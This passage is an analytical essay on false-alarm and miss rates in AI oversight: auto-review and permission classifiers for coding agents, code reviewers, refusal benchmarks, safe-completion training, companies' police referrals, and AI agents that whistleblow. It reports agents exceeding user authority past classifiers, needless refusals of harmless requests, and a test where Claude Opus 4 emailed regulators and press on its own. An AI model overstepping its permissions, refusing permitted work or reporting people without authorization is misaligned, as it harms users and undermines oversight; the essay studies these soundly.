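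OpenAI advises users who see too many harmless requests for review to adjust the sandbox before trying to make the reviewer more permissive, for instance by letting the agent write to one more folder. Those harmless cases then no longer reach the reviewer, which reduces false alarms without changing the reviewer's threshold for dangerous actions. Broad exceptions, such as allowing every command that starts with "python," would also let many dangerous actions skip review.

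### What acceptance rates measure

Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions outside the sandbox in a sample of OpenAI's own traffic. Trębacz and colleagues compared its decisions with those of users, and treat the approval rate as a measure of usability. The rate doesn't measure false alarms, because people also approve dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's permission study did. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Suppose it catches a similar share of dangerous real actions. Its precision, the share of its seven denials that were correct, would then be about 9% if one in a thousand of the 720 reviewed actions was dangerous, and about 93% if one in a hundred was.

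A figure from one of Anthropic's customers has the same weakness. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a denial, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing down legitimate tasks. But if a session has 25 checked actions and the false-positive rate is 0.4%, false alarms alone would cause a denial in 9.5% of sessions.

OpenAI judges its code reviewer mainly by whether authors change their code after a comment, which they did 52.7% of the time. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. It commented on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex. Authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both,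 though the gap could also mean that it makes more mistakes on AI-written code, or that people care less about code they didn't write.

An author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. In a November 2025 talk, Maja Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Several times, she had thought a comment on her own old code was wrong and found that it was right only after an hour's work. A developer who trained the model on first reactions would have penalized it for those comments.

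The percentage of comments that are correct doesn't show whether the reviewer is too cautious, even if the grading is perfect. Suppose 53% are correct, and a comment is worth making if it has at least a 25% chance of being correct. Half of the comments might have a 90% chance and the other half a 16% chance, in which case the reviewer should drop the weaker half. Or every comment might have at least a 45% chance, in which case the reviewer is withholding many that would be worth making. To find out, a developer has to grade the comments closest to the threshold, including some that the reviewer held back.

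Uber's measure can also count a false alarm as addressed when the author changed nothing. A comment counts as addressed if the point doesn't come up in five new reviews of the final code, but a model's comments can vary from one review to the next. A false alarm that would appear in only one review in ten has a 59% chance of being absent from all five. Uber reports that 65% of the model's comments are addressed, compared with 51% of comments by human reviewers. The human figure comes from internal audits and counts only comments that the author considered bugs, so the two rates aren't comparable.

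Misses are harder to count than false alarms. OpenAI measures recall on bugs that an earlier reviewer found and people confirmed, so a bug that everybody overlooked can't count against the model. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged changes have needed fixing later, but they don't give a number. They also worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee. If engineers check less carefully when the reviewer flags nothing, each miss does more damage, so the threshold for flagging should be lower.

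All of these figures come from companies describing their own products. The companies are often frank (Anthropic calls its 17% miss rate "the honest number"), but they chose the samples and decided what to publish. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that changes made after outside testing had cut auto mode's miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. It gave no new false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell whether auto mode got better at identifying attacks or just blocked more actions. By November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

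### Independent tests

Code reviewers can miss a great deal even when they raise few false alarms. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the project's usual tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Each model worked at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. These are the results for the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5:

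| Effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Medium | 26 of 55 (47%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| High | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |

Raising effort from low to medium caught 11 more wrong changes with no additional false alarms, at a cost of about 41 cents per additional catch. Lowering the threshold would also have caught more, but probably with more false alarms. With the same increase in effort, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, caught eight more wrong changes but also rejected five more correct ones.

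The miss rates may be overstated, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checked. Accepting those changes could have been reasonable. The study also tested Anthropic's models with a general prompt, so its results indicate what AI reviewers can do but can't be used to verify OpenAI's figures.

Anthropic's action checker, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, did much worse on unclear requests than on ordinary traffic. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that made the user's goal clear but not how far the agent could go. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of all actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier does not check. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed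 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

Ji and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 0.4%, because they tested a different workload. Most everyday commands are easy to approve, so a rate measured on them is weak evidence about the cases where judgment matters. A larger penalty for false alarms would not have helped much in their test, because the classifier was making many errors of both kinds, false alarms and misses.

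Sometimes the checker lacks the information it needs. A command called "make clean" may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command refers to. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks with a hidden danger of this kind, and paired each with a harmless task that used the same request and command. They then varied what the checker could see.

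| What the checker sees | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any checker, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A checker that saw only the text could prevent most of that harm only by also blocking most of the harmless twins. Penalizing false alarms would only have trained it to let both versions through, as with the unauthorized agent and its harmless lookalike in *Detecting Shadow AI*. Auto mode, which Wu and colleagues ran with an OpenAI model as the classifier, came close to doing that. It blocked only 3.9% of the twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

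The trial run takes place in a copy of the agent's environment with no network access, and the system restores the original if the checker blocks the command. The system also gives the agent a specific reason for the block, such as that the command overwrote a source file. The agent completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks safely with this checker and 17.6% without one. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm fell from 19.7% to 6.7%, but the share the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because the agent more often declined or stopped to ask.

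Observing the effects of a trial run added about half a second to each approved command and raised the checker's cost from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task. For commands that a sandbox can contain, this seems a much better way to reduce false alarms than a heavier penalty. It works less well for commands meant to change something outside the sandbox, such as a customer's account, because the trial run can show only that the agent tried to make the change.

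## Refusals and reports to authorities, where the wrongly flagged person pays

A chatbot's maker sets the thresholds for refusing a question and for reporting someone to the police, but most of the harm from a false alarm falls on other people. Someone whose question is wrongly refused goes without an answer, and someone wrongly reported may spend weeks in jail.

### Measuring needless refusals

Developers test for wrongful refusal with requests that sound dangerous but aren't. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also includes 200 similar requests that a model should refuse, because otherwise a model that never refuses would get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless requests outright.

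Refusals of clearly harmless requests have since become rare. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports a rate below 0.1% in the company's own tests. But the rate depends on which harmless requests the developer chooses to test, just as a monitor's false-positive rate does. The average can be low even if the rate is much higher for nurses asking about overdoses or novelists asking about poisons.

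Separate filters can add to a chatbot's refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic describe filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The filters cut the success rate of simulated attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

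If that increase is real, it means 3,800 more refusals per million conversations, nearly all of them presumably wrong. Suppose ten of the million are serious attempts to get help with such a weapon. The filters would stop about eight more of them, with roughly 470 needless refusals for each attempt stopped. That seems acceptable for preventing weapons that could kill thousands of people, but not for blocking rude jokes.

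These tests compare a model with its developer's rules, so they can't detect overcaution in the rules themselves. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, even if the information is available elsewhere online. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits apply whatever the user's reason for asking. Teenagers will also lose practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. A historian who can't get an account of an attack has lost something useful, but a test based on the new rules would count the refusal as correct.

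The teen limits also depend on a system that guesses users' ages. An adult it mistakes for a teenager can get the ordinary version back by confirming their age through an outside company, so the wrongly flagged person has to correct the error. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), OpenAI gave no figures on how many adults this affects.

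### Training against harmful answers and needless refusals

A decision to refuse a request applies to everyone who might send it, so under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should imagine all the people who plausibly could. It should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. It can grant other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little damage. By the threshold formula, refusing when one sender in a thousand would cause harm makes sense if a harmful answer is at least 999 times as bad as a needless refusal.

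A model that must either answer fully or refuse has to guess which kind of person is asking. OpenAI's *safe-completion* training, which it used for GPT-5, avoids some of this guessing by judging what the answer contains. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Graders score each answer for safety, $s$, and helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product:

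$$r = s \times h$$

A harmful answer loses reward through $s$, and a needless refusal loses it through $h$. The illustrative scores below are for a question about fireworks that could come from a hobbyist or a bomb-maker.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Flat refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation without the dangerous details | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

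If the question is plainly harmless, a full answer can score 1 on both measures. A flat refusal earns 0.1 instead of 1, so no separate penalty for refusing is necessary.

If a flat refusal of a plainly dangerous request scored zero for helpfulness, multiplying the scores would give it a reward of zero, the same as the most dangerous answer possible. The method avoids this by also giving credit for indirect help, such as explaining the refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

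Yuan and colleagues report that safe-completion training made models safer and more helpful, especially on questions whose answers have both innocent and harmful uses. The result suggests that developers can reduce needless refusals without accepting more harmful answers, at least when a partial answer is possible. Some people with legitimate reasons to ask, such as licensed fireworks technicians, may still need the details that the model has learned to leave out.

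### From an automatic flag to the police

Police referrals usually begin with an automated flag, and a person makes the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems look for signs of violence in what users write and do. Trained staff then read a flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

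Each stage can use a different threshold because a false alarm does more harm at each successive stage. A wrong automatic flag takes up a reviewer's time and lets a stranger read a private conversation. A wrong ban cuts someone off from a service they may depend on, though OpenAI lets users appeal. A wrong referral to the police can bring armed officers to someone's home, which an appeal can't undo.

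For the last stage, OpenAI's October 30 post reports more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. OpenAI credits these referrals with disrupting violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the post doesn't give the number of arrests, the countries involved or a figure for any earlier quarter.

OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that the referrals help. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

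His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Experts interviewed for the BBC also stressed that investigators need the whole conversation (Diniz, 2026, *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*). The replies could show whether he was describing a plan, writing fiction or answering the chatbot's own suggestions. If OpenAI did leave out the replies, sending the full conversation would be an easy way to limit the damage from a mistaken referral.

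In another case, a Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and recorded details about her, including places she often went. OpenAI reported him, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

Anthropic's users can face the same process. On September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old Florida woman allegedly told Claude that she intended to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Early the next morning, another message mentioned a new gun and a "last chance." According to an arrest report cited in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Anthropic's systems flagged the messages and its human reviewers reported them to law enforcement. Anthropic hasn't publicly confirmed how it handled the case.

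Deputies detained her at home, and prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a serious crime in Florida. The sheriff said she had told officers she used the AI like a diary. She apparently hadn't realized that Anthropic's staff could read it (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). Reporting messages like these seems reasonable whatever she intended. But the charge concerns the threat itself, so even a conviction wouldn't show that she would have attacked anyone.

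An older case involving Google is much clearer. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Hill, 2022) describes a father in San Francisco who photographed his son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account. He lost his phone number and years of email and photos.

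### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI closed the account but didn't report it. In February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, according to the authorities.

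In a letter to Canada's AI minister that month, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote that the company had found no "credible and imminent planning" in the conversations. Under its rule at the time, described in *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI might refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Victims' lawyers allege instead that OpenAI's own investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that public relations staff overruled them. OpenAI says public relations considerations played no part.

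If the lawyers are right, the software and the reviewers both performed correctly and the miss happened at the last step, so training the model to flag more readily would not have prevented it. A developer should therefore record the step at which each miss occurred before changing the model's penalties.

Closing the account also gave less protection than it seemed to, because the user opened a second one that OpenAI didn't discover until after the shooting. A ban can stop a company from helping with an attack, but it also ends the conversations in which reviewers might have noticed the danger growing.

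Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. Seven families sued in April, and 30 more people who had been at the school sued in September (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general has asked for a change to Canada's criminal law to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). A federal bill would require protocols for intervening in crises that involve violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026).

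O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and would now report the same account. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time to be reported. In the letter, O'Leary dated the work on these criteria to "several months ago," which suggests that it began before the shooting and that public anger can't fully explain the change.

### Why companies may report too much

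After Tumbler Ridge, everyone could see what OpenAI had missed, but false alarms rarely get such attention. Someone the police question and release has good reason not to tell anyone, and may never learn that a chatbot company was involved. Few such people will make the news, and fewer will have the money to sue.

Suppose a wrong referral does 100 units of harm to the person reported, and a missed attack does 100,000. Suppose the police prevent one in ten of the attacks they hear about. A correct referral then prevents 10,000 units of harm on average, so reporting does more good than harm when the chance of an attack is above 100/10,100, or about 1%.

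The company reaches a very different answer if it counts only its own losses. If a wrong referral loses it 1 unit in staff time and a miss loses it 10,000 units through lawsuits and bad publicity, it minimizes its losses by reporting anyone with more than a 0.01% chance of attacking. Of the referrals just above that threshold, 9,999 in 10,000 are wrong. The threshold is a hundred times too low because the company leaves out the harm to the person reported.

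The gap between the right threshold and the company's widens if the police can rarely prevent an attack. If they prevent only one in a hundred, the right threshold rises to about 9%, while the company's stays at 0.01% because reporting the threat still spares it most of the blame. Banks that report weak suspicions to avoid fines have the same kind of incentive.

Companies also have reasons not to over-report. People may stop using a chatbot if they think it will report them, and police may complain about useless tips. OpenAI's decision in June 2025 shows that a company doesn't always report when in doubt. Two hundred referrals a quarter is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Incentives to over-report exist, but no published figure shows whether OpenAI does.

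David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for a national threshold for reporting. This could reduce both missed cases and false alarms if the law protected companies that don't report cases below the threshold, as well as penalizing those that fail to report cases above it. A law that only penalized failures to report would add to the existing pressure to report. The person reported also needs some protection, such as a right to learn about the referral once the police have closed the case.

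### What would reveal the error rate

We can infer almost nothing from the number of referrals about how many were mistaken. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning an attack. Software that catches 80% of the planners and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000 produces 40 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones. If human reviewers refer 38 of the 40 and 0.3% of the 50,000, the police receive 188 reports, of which about 150 are false alarms. If the reviewers wrongly referred only 0.03%, the police would receive 53 reports, 15 of them false. The share of false reports depends heavily on small differences in the reviewers' accuracy, which the company doesn't publish.

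OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and then another every six months. It has promised "relevant data" but hasn't committed to publishing referral outcomes or error rates. To estimate the errors, outsiders would need at least:

- the number of conversations that the software flagged and that reviewers passed on at each stage
- what the police did after each referral, including cases they closed without action
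- an independent judgment of whether each referral was reasonable on the evidence the reviewers had
- the number of known attackers whose accounts the company had seen and not reported

The third item is necessary because outcomes alone don't reliably show whether a referral was justified. A police visit may prevent an attack and leave no proof that one was coming, while an arrest may later prove to be a mistake. Outside experts could read all 200 of a quarter's referrals in a few weeks. They should judge them without knowing the outcomes, since anyone who knows that an attack followed will find the warning signs obvious.

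Checking a random sample of unreported accounts won't work for the last item, though a developer can check for missed bugs that way. If one unreported account in 100,000 belongs to a future attacker, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. The company has to start from known attacks and search for the attackers' accounts, which is how OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account.

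OpenAI has published more about its detection of child abuse images. It made 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. In November it released a new image classifier. It estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

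If 300 of every 1,000 images the old tool flagged were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 300. False alarms would fall from 700 to 220, with almost no additional misses. Better detection can evidently spare many innocent people without biasing the model against flagging, though the figures are OpenAI's own estimates.

Even these figures don't show exactly how many flags were false alarms. At fal, a company that tested the classifier, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material, but some of the other 28% could have been abuse images that were already known. At another company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but some of the rest may have been real violations that the company punished less severely.

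### Models that report wrongdoing themselves

In all these cases, employees decided whether to call the police. An AI agent with access to email could contact the authorities without asking anyone. In one of Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, the model worked for a fictional drug company and found evidence that the company had falsified its trial data. The model had been instructed to act boldly, and it emailed regulators and a news organization. Anthropic wrote in its system card that such reporting may be appropriate in principle, but warned that it could misfire if users give the model incomplete or misleading information.

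In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues tested this behavior across many models with staged cases of misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between developers' models. Models reported much more often when told to act morally, and less often when given a more complicated task or more alternatives to reporting. The effect of task complexity suggests that a model's judgment of the evidence isn't the main influence on whether it reports.

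According to *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the broad definition of an attempt covers emails to an internal compliance team as well as to the government or the press, and even saving incriminating messages in an unapproved folder. A high rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model often contacts the police. And since the misconduct in these cases was real within the story, the rates don't show how often a model would accuse an innocent company.

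Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to "basically rule out" unauthorized whistleblowing for now. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle once the model has exhausted other options. But it thinks that Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. It also acknowledges that an exemplary human professional might act differently. Claude can still object, refuse to take part, or report a concern through an authorized reporting channel.

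The best argument for letting models report is that they may be the only witnesses. As agents take over accounting and record-keeping, fewer employees will see the documents that reveal a fraud. A company that wants to hide something could assign the work to a model that never reports. Slavkovik and colleagues also argue that models could expose wrongdoing by their own makers, such as using software to collect personal data after users have refused consent.

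Scale is one of the main arguments against letting AI agents report suspected wrongdoing to authorities. Suppose agents handle ten million company tasks a day, and ten of those tasks involve serious fraud. A model that reports 90% of the frauds and one in 10,000 innocent tasks would make nine correct accusations a day and about 1,000 false ones. A human accountant with the same error rate might never make a false accusation in their career. The accountant can also ask a colleague whether a strange payment has an innocent explanation, while an agent may have only the files for its task.

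Someone could also plant false evidence to make a model accuse a rival. A careful investigator would try to find out where a document came from, but a model may have no way to check. A false accusation can damage a person's reputation before any investigation begins, and it isn't clear who would be legally liable. Slavkovik and colleagues say governments need to decide who is liable and whether to protect engineers who build models that report wrongdoing.

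They propose that a model report first to the company's internal compliance staff, then to an independent auditor, and finally to a regulator, though it may skip the first step in an emergency. A report counts as protected whistleblowing only if it is coherent and doesn't contradict reliable records. This screening would catch some invented accusations, but not a plausible one about events that nobody recorded. The proposal covers only reports about the company that makes or deploys the model. Reports about users raise the separate question of when a model may break confidentiality, and Slavkovik and colleagues favor very strong privacy protection in people's homes.

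Reporting internally first protects the accused because someone with more information can look for an innocent explanation before an outsider hears of the case. This works badly if the person who receives the report is committing the fraud, so an auditor that person can't fire would be safer. A developer could then set a fairly low threshold for reports to the auditor and let humans decide whether to contact the police or the press.
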